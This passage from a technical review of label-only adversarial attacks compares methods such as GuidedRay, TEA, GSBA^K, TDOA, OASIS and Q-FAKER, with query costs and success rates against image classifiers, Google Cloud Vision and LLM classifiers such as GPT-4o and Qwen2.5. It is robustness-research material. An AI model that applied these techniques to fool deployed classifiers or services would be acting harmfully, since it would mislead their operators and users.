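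*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers using images of the same size, with ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries on 1,000 images from each dataset. The maximum change per pixel value was 0.01 for untargeted attacks and 0.03 for targeted ones, so success rates are comparable only between attacks with the same goal.

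| Attack | Untargeted, 10 classes | Untargeted, 100 classes | Targeted, 10 classes | Targeted, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 39.7% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 16.6% |
| RayS | 54.1% | 74.3% | 38.9% | 3.0% |
| GuidedRay | 56.6% | 75.8% | 81.0% | 30.4% |

For all six attacks in the study, untargeted success rose and targeted success fell as the number of classes grew. A difference in the classifiers' accuracy may explain part of the untargeted rise. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 79.9% of ordinary images, compared with 95.2% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so it may have chosen more of its correct labels by a narrow margin.

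### How many bits a query yields

A label from 1,000 classes can carry up to log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, compared with at most one bit for a two-class verdict, but it reaches that maximum only if all 1,000 labels are equally likely. Near a photograph of a dog, most probes return "dog" or one of a few neighbouring labels, so an attacker gets far less than 9.97 bits per query on average.

An attacker who reduces the label to a verdict also discards part of what it carries. If a share p of probes gets a "yes", the average information in a verdict is

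h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit on average when half the answers are "yes", and about 0.08 bits when 1% are. Suppose that 50% of the probes around some image return "dog", 49% "cat" and 1% "fish". The label then carries 1.07 bits on average. An untargeted attacker who checks only whether the label is still "dog" gets one bit of this. An attacker who checks only whether it is "fish" gets 0.08 bits and loses the 0.99 bits that distinguish "dog" from "cat".

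*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) shows why such counts matter. The attacker does not know which of many possible classifiers training produced. If any one change to the image fools only a small share of them, the attacker needs many possible changes and must use the answers to choose among them. With q yes-or-no verdicts, an attack can lead to at most 2^q different changes, and with q labels from 1,000 classes, at most 1,000^q. Suppose each change fools one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible classifiers. To succeed against all of them, an attacker needs at least 100 verdicts or 11 labels. If only 1% of the verdicts are "yes", the minimum rises to about 1,240 verdicts on average. Practical attacks may need far more queries, but the ratio between these minimums shows how little an attacker learns from a question with a predictable answer.

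### When another label shows progress

To recover the discarded bits, a targeted attacker would have to interpret labels other than t. The linear example shows why this is hard. If the attacker moves two units in the direction in which "fish" gains fastest on "dog", the classifier returns "cat" and the "fish" margin falls from 3.0 to 1.6. If the attacker instead moves two units in the direction in which "cat" gains fastest on "dog", the classifier also returns "cat", but the "fish" margin rises to 3.6. The attacker sees the same label change both times and can't tell that the first step helped and the second did harm.

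A third label is informative if the attacker has independent evidence that its region borders that of t. This evidence could come from a surrogate model or an image of class t. On the line from the photograph to that image, the last label before t belongs to a class whose region meets that of t at that point. Similarity in meaning is a weaker guide, because a classifier need not place "wolf" between "dog" and "fox". A hill climber that rewarded "wolf" as a halfway point might settle deep inside the "wolf" region, where every small change returns "wolf" and the attacker again can't tell which changes help.

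Any wrong label counts as success for an untargeted attacker, but knowing which wrong label the system returned might still be useful. Where the regions for "dog", "cat" and "wolf" meet, HopSkipJump's average of verdicts mixes the directions of two boundaries. An attacker who treated the wrong labels "cat" and "wolf" separately could follow one boundary at a time. The white-box result with one fixed wrong class suggests this could help, although that attack used derivatives instead of labels.

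### Why a chosen label is hard to reach

Targeted attacks start from an image of the chosen class because random noise almost never produces a particular label, as Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) note in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. The untargeted version of their attack, qFool, relies on the boundary being nearly flat close to the photograph. It estimates which way the boundary faces at one point and searches from the photograph along that direction. An image of another class is much farther away, and the boundary may curve too much over that distance for one estimate to be enough. The targeted version therefore makes a new estimate at each of a series of points, much as HopSkipJump does.

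The classifier also has to recognise the starting image as the target class. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), which confines the changes to a patch of the image, targeted attacks that started from a single-colour image almost never succeeded. A photograph of the target class from the internet will do, provided the system under attack recognises it correctly. The choice of photograph can still affect the success rate and the number of queries.

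Targeted attacks also have longer plateaus, because the attacker can use only the boundary around t. On the straight line toward "fish" in the example, the untargeted verdict changes after 0.8 units, while the targeted verdict stays "no" for 5.2 units, through the whole "cat" region.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often a direction leads to the target class at all. They used sign directions, as in RayS, where every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. For each of 5,000 photographs per dataset, they took the signs of the difference between the photograph and a second image, then checked for the target label at 200 distances along that direction.

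| Dataset | Classes | Second image from another class | Second image from the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, using an image of the target class to choose the direction makes success about 20 times as likely, but nine in ten of these directions still miss the class. Moving straight toward the image would always reach the class, but the sign direction keeps only whether each pixel value should rise or fall, not by how much, so it usually misses.

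Classes also differ in how easy they are to enter. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) reports that one network's "ship" class was relatively easy to leave and relatively hard to enter. It suggests that the class may occupy a long, thin region with natural images close to its edge. Most classes in that experiment were roughly as easy to enter as to leave, but a targeted success rate can still depend on which pairs of classes the testers chose.

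### Both goals under one protocol

Cheng and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 random images for each test. In the targeted tests, the target was always the next class in numerical order. The table pairs results with similar query counts and gives the average Euclidean distance from the original image.

| Dataset and attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
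|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 1.12 after 60,293 queries | 2.01 after 58,508 |
| MNIST, distance objective g(θ) | 1.05 after 51,683 | 1.77 after 57,741 |
| MNIST, white-box attack | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 0.158 after 123,879 | 0.221 after 140,572 |
| CIFAR-10, distance objective g(θ) | 0.145 after 133,662 | 0.237 after 141,437 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box attack | 0.101 | 0.190 |

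For about the same number of queries, the targeted images ended 40% to 80% farther from the originals than the untargeted ones. Targeted attacks need many more queries to reach the same distance. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack reduced the distance objective to an average of 0.205 after 40,941 queries, while the targeted attack was still at 0.230 after 186,753, more than four and a half times as many.

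In the white-box rows, the Carlini-Wagner attack had full access to the network, yet it also needed changes 43% larger on MNIST and 88% larger on CIFAR-10 when it had to reach a particular class than when any wrong class would do. Much of the extra distance therefore comes from where the target class lies, and a better search would not remove that part. Both datasets have only ten classes, so these figures are a poor guide to the gap with a thousand classes.

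### Moving the target image toward the photograph

A few hundred queries are too few for an attacker to spend any on estimating the direction of a boundary that is still far from the photograph. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, alter the target image directly before using boundary methods. In one of their examples, the photograph shows a spoonbill and the target image shows a bee-eater. The attacker has to make the bee-eater image look like the spoonbill photograph while the system still labels it "bee-eater".

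Their attack, TEA, rests on the idea that the outlines in the target image do most to preserve its label. The attacker finds them with an edge filter and builds a mask M, with values near 1 along the edges and near 0 in smooth areas. The basic update to the current image x_k, with x as the photograph to imitate, is

x_{k+1} = x_k + α(x − x_k)(1 − M),

multiplied out pixel by pixel. Smooth areas move toward the photograph by a fraction α, while the edges hardly change. The attacker enlarges the step by 10% after each query that keeps the label, and stops at the first one that loses it. In the bee-eater example, this stage took 15 queries and removed about 20% of the distance.

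The attacker then repeats the process in small patches where the two images still differ strongly, fading out the change toward the edge of each patch to avoid creating new outlines. After 25 failures in a row, the attacker switches to a boundary method called CGBA-H.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures on four classifiers. TEA took an average of 251 queries to cut the distance between the images by 60%, and the next fastest attack, AHA, took 845. But a 60% cut leaves changes too obvious for an adversarial example in the usual sense. After 500 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance was 46.8, which for images of this size means that a typical pixel value is off by about 31 levels out of 255. After 20,000 queries, the distance was down to 4.0, or between two and three levels, and the boundary method used most of those queries.

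The early lead also fades. On ResNet-50, the combined attack was at 41.1 and AHA at 52.1 after 1,000 queries, but both were at about 18 after 5,000. TEA mainly helps the search reach its useful part sooner.

HopSkipJump made very little progress in these tests. On one classifier, VGG16, its median distance was 85.219 after both 5,000 and 20,000 queries. This could be an extreme plateau, but identical values to three decimal places may equally come from the settings or the implementation.

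### GuidedRay

TEA starts inside the target region, since its starting point is an image of the target class. Attacks that search over signs can't take this for granted, because the sign direction toward such an image usually misses. GuidedRay addresses this first step. Its attacker generates many different directions and spends a single query on each:

1. Take a reference image of the target class and alter it at random, by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or shifting its colours.
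2. Subtract the photograph and keep only the sign of each difference.
3. Move from the photograph in that sign direction, as far as the altered reference is from the photograph in Euclidean distance, and query the result.
4. If the label is t, find the boundary by binary search and continue with the block flips of RayS. If not, discard the direction and start again.

For example, a photograph might have only three pixel values, (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and the altered reference might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.4). The differences are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, with signs plus, minus, minus and a Euclidean norm of 0.3. Each value therefore moves by 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, and the attacker queries (0.47, 0.23, 0.43). The label may differ from the reference's because this point is close to the reference but not equal to it. If the test fails, the direction may still be useful, since the target region might lie at another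 distance, but a full search along every candidate direction would take far more queries. GuidedRay treats every label other than t as a failure and doesn't distinguish between them.

Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five earlier attacks. Each attack had one reference image, except RayS, which uses none. The table compares GuidedRay with the earlier attack that had the highest success rate at 5,000 queries.

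| Dataset and largest change per value | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | Bounce | 0.4% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

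The ImageNet figures are better than those for CIFAR-100, despite ten times as many classes, because the bound is nearly seven times looser, allowing every pixel value to move by 51 levels out of 255. RayS, which starts from the all-plus direction regardless of the target class, had no success in targeted attacks on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks on the same classifier, with a bound of 0.03, it succeeded on 93.4% of images and GuidedRay on 93.9%. Finding a first direction is therefore an obstacle mainly for targeted attacks.

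On ImageNet, nearly all of the attack's failures come from not finding a usable direction. With one reference and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found one for 42.0% of images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the complete attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. Yuan and colleagues also report that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of ImageNet directions from unaltered references, but their scan of 200 distances along directions of the same kind found the target for only 10.1%. A scan should find at least about as many as a single test, so the two experiments must have differed in some way the paper does not explain. The success rates in the table don't depend on either figure.

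A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 shows why variety matters. Yuan and colleagues built sets of 200 directions from images of the target class. Individual directions reached the target about as often in the sets that stayed closest to the original direction (38.1%) as in the most varied sets (40.3%). But 98% of the varied sets contained at least one working direction, compared with 73% of the similar sets. Directions close to a bad one tend to fail too, so many more attempts from the same start may add little. When they gave RayS a single direction from a target image, without the varied candidates, it improved only modestly on CIFAR-100.

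Several reference images give the attacker several independent starts. These are GuidedRay's success rates within 5,000 queries:

| Reference images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 | not tested | not tested | 77.4% |
| 50 | not tested | 49.1% | not tested |

On ImageNet, two extra reference images added more than 17 percentage points, well over the gap between GuidedRay and the closest competing method. With ten references instead of one, the average number of queries used to find a direction fell from 1,292 to 334 on CIFAR-10 and from 6,264 to 3,289 on ImageNet. The gain is less consistent at small query budgets. At 500 queries on CIFAR-10, ten references did slightly worse than three.

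The rival attacks had no extra references, so the experiment does not show how much they too would gain from a choice of starting points. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has images the target system assigns to class t. An attacker without them would have to use a query to check each candidate image, which would take few queries for "dog" but possibly many for a label the system rarely returns.

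## Partial scores, ranked lists and open label sets

GuidedRay's attacker treats every label other than the target as a failure, even if the system ranked the target second. Many systems return several labels at once, sometimes with scores. A targeted attacker can use such a reply to measure progress as long as it includes the target label. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues built an attack for each of three kinds of output: scores for every class, scores for the top k classes, and a ranked list of k labels without scores. Newer methods need far fewer queries, but these attacks still show what an attacker can use in place of missing scores.

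### Gradients from the target's score

If the system returns every class score, the attacker starts at the dog photograph and tries to raise P(t | x), the probability of the target class t, say "fish". The estimator for the margin compared each probe with the unmoved image. Ilyas and colleagues instead send probes in opposite pairs, a small distance σ along each of m random directions:

g = (1/(2mσ)) Σ (P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ

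Suppose perturbing the image in one direction gives "fish" a probability of 0.012, and perturbing it in the opposite direction gives 0.008. The difference of 0.004 gives the first direction a positive weight. Curvature changes the probability by about the same amount in both cases, so the subtraction removes most of its effect.

Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries, in 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate g. The attacker then moves every pixel value up or down by 0.01 according to the sign of g. Because the image has 268,203 values and g is built from only 25 directions, the typical cosine between g and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The attack still works because hundreds of steps each contribute a little in the right direction, while their errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel.

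### When only the top labels carry scores

This attack can't start if the system scores only its top few labels, because "fish" is missing from the reply to a dog photograph. The attacker therefore starts from an image of a fish, as in the boundary attacks, and keeps "fish" in the list throughout. The attack alternates between two moves:

1. Clip every pixel value to within ε of its value in the photograph, with ε a little smaller than before.
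2. Estimate the gradient of the "fish" score and take a step that raises it.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.9 in the fish image and 0.2 in the dog photograph. Clipping with the starting ε of 0.5 lowers it to 0.7. When ε reaches its final value of 0.05, the pixel can be no higher than 0.25. Each clip makes the image look more like the dog and usually lowers the score for "fish", which the next gradient step is meant to raise again.

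The attacker at first lowers ε by 0.001 at a time. If a step would push the target class, "fish", out of the list, the attacker tries a shorter one. If even the shortest permitted step fails, the attacker returns to the previous ε and halves the size of later reductions. The Boundary Attack works similarly, but its attacker learns that a step was too large only when the label changes, whereas an attacker with scores can see beforehand how close the target is to dropping out of the list.

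A longer list gives the attacker more freedom. With k = 5, "fish" can drop as low as fifth place during the attack, whereas with k = 1 it must remain the top label throughout.

### A score built from ranks

Without scores, the attacker still sees where "fish" stands in the list. Ilyas and colleagues turn its position into a number:

R(x) = k − rank of t

When the system returns a ranked list of k = 5 labels, the score R is 4 if the target label is first and 0 if it is fifth. R often stays the same when the image changes slightly, so the attacker makes n copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, and averages R over the copies. The attacker uses this average as a proxy for the target label's probability, which the system does not return.

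Suppose that "fish" comes fourth in 30 of 50 noisy copies and third in the other 20. R is 1 for fourth place and 2 for third, so the average is (30 × 1 + 20 × 2)/50 = 1.4. If a small change to the image moves five more copies from fourth place to third, the average rises to 1.5, even though the image without noise may still put "fish" fourth. The attacker can use this average in place of the probability in the partial-score attack.

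The proxy is noisy. In this example, two averages of 50 copies would differ by about 0.1 from chance alone, as much as the improvement. The proxy also has plateaus, because the noise in the experiments changed each pixel value by at most 0.001. It therefore changes only when the image is very close to a point where the ranking changes. If "fish" comes fourth in all 50 copies, the average stays at exactly 1 after most small changes to the image. Shrinking ε helps because it keeps pushing the image toward the edge of the region where "fish" holds its place.

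The formula also gives no value for a copy whose list does not include "fish". This matters most for k = 1, where R is 0 whenever "fish" is the top label. If a missing target also counted as 0, the proxy would never change. The attacker has to give a missing target a lower value, such as −1, and the proxy then measures the share of copies that lost the label.

### What the missing scores cost

The table breaks down the query counts of the three attacks on Inception v3. The last two columns are calculated from Ilyas and colleagues' settings and exclude the queries that check whether the target is still in the list.

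| Output used | Success rate | Images | Median queries | Queries per gradient estimate | Estimates in a median attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 99.2% | 1,000 | 11,550 | 50 | about 230 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 1,000 | 49,624 | 50 | about 990 |
| Top label only | 90% | 100 | 2.7 million | 2,500 | about 1,080 |

The two attacks with restricted output need a similar number of gradient estimates, but removing the last score multiplied the median query count by 54, to 2.7 million. Nearly all of that increase comes from querying 50 noisy copies at each of 50 probe points. The 2.7 million therefore reflects one query-intensive way of replacing a score, and later label-only attacks need fewer queries. HopSkipJump, for example, does not average over noisy copies and uses every probe to test a new direction.

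The increase from 11,550 to 49,624 queries reflects a change of algorithm as well as the loss of information. An attacker who sees all the scores starts at the photograph and stays within the bound, while one who sees a single score starts at an image of another class and has to cross most of the distance to the photograph. Both restricted attacks were run with k = 1, so these results do not show how much a longer ranked list would reduce the number of queries.

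### The Google Cloud Vision attack

Ilyas and colleagues then used the partial-score attack on Google Cloud Vision, which chose from several thousand labels and returned at most ten per image. The service gave a photograph of skiers labels such as "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog", which the attackers chose as the target. They started from a photograph of a dog that the service recognised. Allowing a maximum change of 0.1 from the photograph of skiers, twice the bound in the ImageNet tests, they produced an image that looks like the skiers and has "Dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%.

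A targeted attack can still work when the label set is open, because the attacker only has to know one label and find one image that receives it. The scores do not have to be probabilities, because the attack only requires the target's score to rise as the image improves.

The varying length of the list would have caused more trouble for the rank proxy. A target label in fourth place gives R = 1 in a list of five labels and R = 5 in a list of nine, so R could rise because the service added labels at the bottom. An attacker could avoid this by counting places from the top and giving a fixed penalty when the target is missing.

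The case is a single demonstration, without a success rate or a query count. Whether the attack succeeded also depends on what counts as an error. It put a false label at the top of the list but did not remove the correct description. Below "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal", the service still listed "Snow", "Winter" and "Ice", which are reasonable labels for a picture of skiers.

### Success when several labels come back

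Suppose a tagging service returns "dog, sofa, cushion" for the original photograph, and the attacker wants it to return "cat". The table compares four possible tests of success on five invented replies.

| Reply to the altered photograph | Top label changed | Original labels removed | All originals removed | "Cat" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, dog, cushion | yes | 0 of 3 | no | no |
| dog, sofa, cat | no | 1 of 3 | no | yes |
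| cat, dog, sofa | yes | 1 of 3 | no | yes |
| cat, table, rug | yes | 3 of 3 | yes | yes |
| puppy, couch, pillow | yes | 3 of 3 | yes | no |

The first reply lists the same three labels in a different order and passes the top-label test. The last reply passes the strictest untargeted test even though every word in it is correct.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, propose a graded measure for text classifiers that return a varying number of labels. With Y for the original set of labels and Y′ for the set after the attack, each text scores

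1 − |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y|,

which is the share of original labels that disappeared. If a text goes from "joy, surprise, love" to "joy, anger", it scores 2/3. The measure ignores additions, so a reply of "joy, surprise, love, anger" scores 0 despite the new label. An average of 50% is also ambiguous: the attack may have removed every label from half the texts, or half the labels from every text.

### Filling the top K places

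Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, study a stricter goal, where the attacker must change the whole list of the K highest-scoring classes. Their attack uses the scores of all classes, so K defines the attacker's goal rather than how many scores the system returns.

For an image with one true label, an untargeted attack succeeds when that label is no longer among the top K. The attacker raises the difference between the K-th highest score among the other classes and the score of the true class. If the scores are dog 0.50 (the true class), wolf 0.20, fox 0.10 and cat 0.05, this difference is −0.30 for K = 1. For K = 3 it is −0.45, because three classes have to overtake "dog". A targeted attack succeeds when the top K classes are exactly the K that the attacker chose, in any order.

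The paper is less consistent for images with several true labels. Its stated success condition holds as soon as one true label leaves the top K, but the quantity that guides the attack becomes positive only when K other classes outrank every true label. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results of the multi-label experiments, because those attacks were targeted.

A targeted attacker has to raise several scores together, and a change that helps one target class may hurt another. Suppose three target classes have probabilities 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One random change makes them 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, and another makes them 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest probability by 0.01, but only the first helps all three classes. GSBA^K multiplies the number of classes that improve by their total gain, so the first change gets a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 and the second gets 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. The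 attacker averages the changes with these weights to estimate a direction. If a change lowers the lowest probability, the attacker applies the same rule to the classes whose probabilities fell and reverses the direction.

Once the attacker has an image with the right top K, they use binary search to find the boundary between it and the photograph. They then move along the boundary to make the change to the photograph smaller, much as HopSkipJump does, but use scores to weight the probes. Finding the first suitable image alone took a median of about 1,800 queries for one target label, 2,750 for two and 3,900 for three.

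Reza and colleagues compared GSBA^K on ResNet-50 with a Square Attack they adapted to the same goals. Each cell gives the success rate of the adapted Square Attack, followed by that of GSBA^K. The Euclidean bound was 2 for untargeted attacks and 4 for targeted ones.

| K | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 30,000 queries | Targeted, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% / 50.4% | 96.3% / 99.3% | 79.6% / 98.6% |
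| 2 | 30.7% / 25.6% | 85.0% / 97.2% | 52.4% / 92.0% |
| 3 | 19.8% / 17.3% | 72.3% / 93.9% | 31.8% / 78.8% |
| 4 | 14.3% / 12.4% | 66.8% / 92.6% | 19.7% / 63.4% |

At 1,000 queries, the older method does slightly better for every K. GSBA^K does much better with large query budgets, especially when the attacker is targeting several specific labels. The targeted results are probably better than they would be for arbitrary labels. Reza and colleagues took each set of target labels from the classifier's top K for a real image, so the classifier already ranked those labels together for at least one image.

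The tests also covered less natural combinations of labels, using a classifier for photographs with several true labels, trained on 20 kinds of object. With 40,000 queries and a perturbation bound of 4, GSBA^K forced two chosen labels into the top two places on 83% of 100 images when the targets were the wrong labels with the highest initial scores. Its success rate was 53% both for random wrong labels and for the lowest-scoring ones. The adapted Square Attack succeeded on 66%, 15% and 3% of images in the same three settings. Success therefore depends heavily on how far the target labels are from the system's original answer, and a success rate for "targeted top-2 attacks" is hard to interpret unless readers know how the targets were chosen.

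### Classifiers that write their labels

A language model can work as a classifier if the prompt asks it to choose a label from a list. Because it writes the label as text, it may give one that is not on the list. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to choose among "Sadness", "Joy", "Love", "Anger", "Fear" and "Surprise" and answers "Happy".

Suppose the model answers "Joy" for the original text and "Happy" for an altered one. An exact-match test counts this as a successful attack because the strings differ, but it is a false success, since the system made no relevant error. If an attack causes real errors on 30 of 100 texts and only a change of wording on another 15, the measured success rate is 45% instead of 30%.

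Such cases can be more common in an attack than in ordinary use. The attacker stops at the first altered text that changes the answer, and switching the answer from "Joy" to "Happy" may take a smaller edit than switching it to "Anger". The search therefore tends to find texts for which the model's answer changes easily between synonyms. A tester can avoid this by mapping each answer to the allowed list before comparing, so that "Happy" counts as "Joy", and reporting answers that match no allowed label separately.

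Even with a fixed list of labels, some cases are unclear. SST5, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Moving from "positive" to "very positive" changes the label, but it is a much smaller error than moving to "negative", and people might disagree about which grade was right to begin with.

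### Fifty texts and three clusters

Wang and colleagues deal with open labels by replacing them with a few coarse ones that the attacker controls. "Joy", "Happy" and "Love" all express something positive, so an attack that moves a text out of the positive group should change its label whatever word the model uses. Their attack, TDOA, works as follows:

1. Query the target system with 50 texts and record the labels.
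2. Turn each text and its labels into a list of numbers with a public language model, and sort the 50 lists into three clusters.
3. Train a small surrogate model to predict the cluster from the text.
4. For the text under attack, find the cluster whose average text is least similar to it.
5. Remove each word in turn and see how much the surrogate's probability for that distant cluster rises, then replace the most influential words with synonyms that raise it further.
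6. Stop when the surrogate changes its answer or similarity to the original text falls to 0.94, and send the result to the target system.

The surrogate gives a numerical score for each of three fixed classes, so the attacker has full feedback again. But the scores are for the surrogate's clusters, so the attacker relies on the altered texts transferring to the target system. The attacker uses the target's replies to these texts only to check whether a finished text worked.

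The table gives success rates against two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The Emotion dataset contains Twitter messages with six emotion labels. CE Attack asks the model to state its confidence in words, which gives a richer signal than the labels alone that HQA-Attack uses.

| Attack | Queries per text | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
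| TDOA, one candidate | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five candidates | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| CE Attack | 12 to 17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| HQA-Attack | about 7 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 36.3% | 32.4% |

The count of one query per text excludes the 50 queries used to label the training texts. Those 50 are negligible when spread over 1,000 attacked texts, but an attacker targeting a single text would need 51 queries.

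Synonyms are a more serious problem for these figures. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a language model as successful whenever the answer differs from the original, and they describe no step that merges answers with the same meaning. A change from "Joy" to "Happy" would therefore count as a success, although their method treats the two as equivalent when it builds the clusters. An unknown share of the reported successes may be false.

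Trying five candidates makes this worse, since the attack succeeds if any one of them changes the answer. If a harmless rewording had a 10% chance of changing the model's answer, at least one of five independent attempts would change it 41% of the time. A control with random synonyms would show how much of the gain from 40.8% to 63.7% came from the attack. The comparison with HQA-Attack is also uncertain because its GPT-4.1 results, including average similarity and query count, are identical on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

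Multi-label classifiers can't invent labels, because they choose from a fixed set. On three of these models and two datasets, TDOA removed 29.3% to 52.9% of the original labels with one candidate per text. The best earlier label-only attack removed 19.8% to 28.2%. These results are better evidence that the method transfers, though replacing one positive emotion with another still counts as removing a label.

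It is less clear that the clusters work, as intended, by capturing broad meanings such as "positive" and "negative". When Wang and colleagues turned the texts and labels into numbers in other ways, success stayed between 40% and 50% and no method was consistently best. These methods included one-hot encoding, which gives every item its own position and contains no information about similarity of meaning. Raising the number of clusters from two to four increased average success on the language models from 38.0% to 50.4%, but lowered similarity to the original text from 0.976 to 0.947. Part of the gain may come from changing the texts more. Wang and colleagues also apply the attack to translation, which they treat as classification with infinitely many labels.

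### One chain of attacks for several classifiers

Different label-only attacks can also succeed on different texts. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run three such attacks in sequence. Each starts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence ends when one attack changes the label while replacing at most 10% of the words and keeping a similarity of at least 0.9.

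An evolutionary search chose three of seven attacks and their order, using 100 film reviews and a local model, BERT. The same chain was then used for every other dataset and classifier. It starts with HQAAttack, which finds an altered text that gets a wrong label and then brings it closer to the original, much like the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues. VIWHard comes next and uses a local model to choose important words. TextHacker comes last and keeps a record of which edits changed the label. There are only 210 possible chains, so all of them could have been tested locally, which would have removed any doubt about the search.

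The table shows success rates on Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. The zero-shot version received only instructions, while the fine-tuned version had further training for the task. LimeAttack was the best single attack on the zero-shot version for all four datasets, and HQAAttack was the best on the fine-tuned version.

| Version and attack | SST-2 (2 classes) | AG News (4) | Yahoo (10) | Yelp (2) |
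|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, LimeAttack | 47.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| Zero-shot, HQAAttack | 18.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| Zero-shot, OASIS | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Fine-tuned, LimeAttack | 22.9% | 15.7% | 22.1% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, HQAAttack | 37.5% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, OASIS | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |

OASIS beats the best single attack everywhere, but often by only one or two percentage points. Its advantage is clearer for an attacker who doesn't know which attack will suit the target. On Yahoo, LimeAttack did much better than HQAAttack against the zero-shot version and much worse against the fine-tuned one. A tester who had picked the wrong attack would have missed more than half of the weaknesses the other found.

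Chen and colleagues also built a chain from the three attacks that did best on their own in the local test, again starting with HQAAttack. It succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo texts with the fine-tuned model, although HQAAttack alone reached 55.8%. The first attack in a chain has the full budget, so adding two more after it should not lower the success rate by six points. The two tests must have differed in some way the paper does not explain, so OASIS's lead of less than a point on the same data is hard to rely on.

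The paper also doesn't explain how Qwen's written answers were turned into labels. If an answer outside the list counted as a changed label, the zero-shot results would have the same weakness as those for TDOA. Some damaged sentences also pass the similarity threshold. One text for another classifier was accepted because its label had changed and its similarity score was high enough, but it begins "coldly are now two signs", where the original evidently had "there", and a reader would notice the error at once.

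### An attack without feedback

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) tests an attack that sends nothing to the target system until it submits a single finished text, which provides a baseline for judging how much queries help an attacker. The attacker knows the task, such as spam detection, and trains a small surrogate classifier for it on a different dataset. The surrogate is built on top of GPT-2, an early text generator. The attacker keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 generate the rest, using the surrogate's gradient to steer each new word away from the correct label.

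Na and colleagues compared this with attacks that could make ten queries per text. The table shows the results for two spam datasets and two datasets of sensitive information. On all four, the best competing attack was CT-GAT, a text generator trained on a large collection of earlier adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Q-FAKER, no feedback | Best rival, up to 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Assassin (spam) | 5.1% | 1.1% |
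| Enron (spam) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 43.3% | 10.0% |

Attacks that get no feedback succeed on anywhere from almost no texts to more than half. A query-based attack that succeeds on 50% of texts could therefore get nearly all of that success from its queries on one dataset and very little on another. Papers that report only the final success rate don't show how much the queries contributed.

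Several of the rival attacks first measure how important each word is, which can take one query per word, so they may use up their ten queries before replacing anything. They also replace individual characters or words, whereas Q-FAKER rewrites half the text, and that greater freedom may explain much of the difference in results. The table therefore does not show that making ten queries is worse than making none.

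The altered text may also no longer deserve its old label. A message whose second half has changed may no longer be spam, in which case letting it through the filter is correct. Na and colleagues asked four people to judge 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. On Assassin, the judges assigned the correct label to 94% of the altered texts and 97% of the originals. On FAS, the figures were 82% and 84%. Most of the altered texts therefore seem to keep their label. The judges rated how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning at about 3.8 out of 5.

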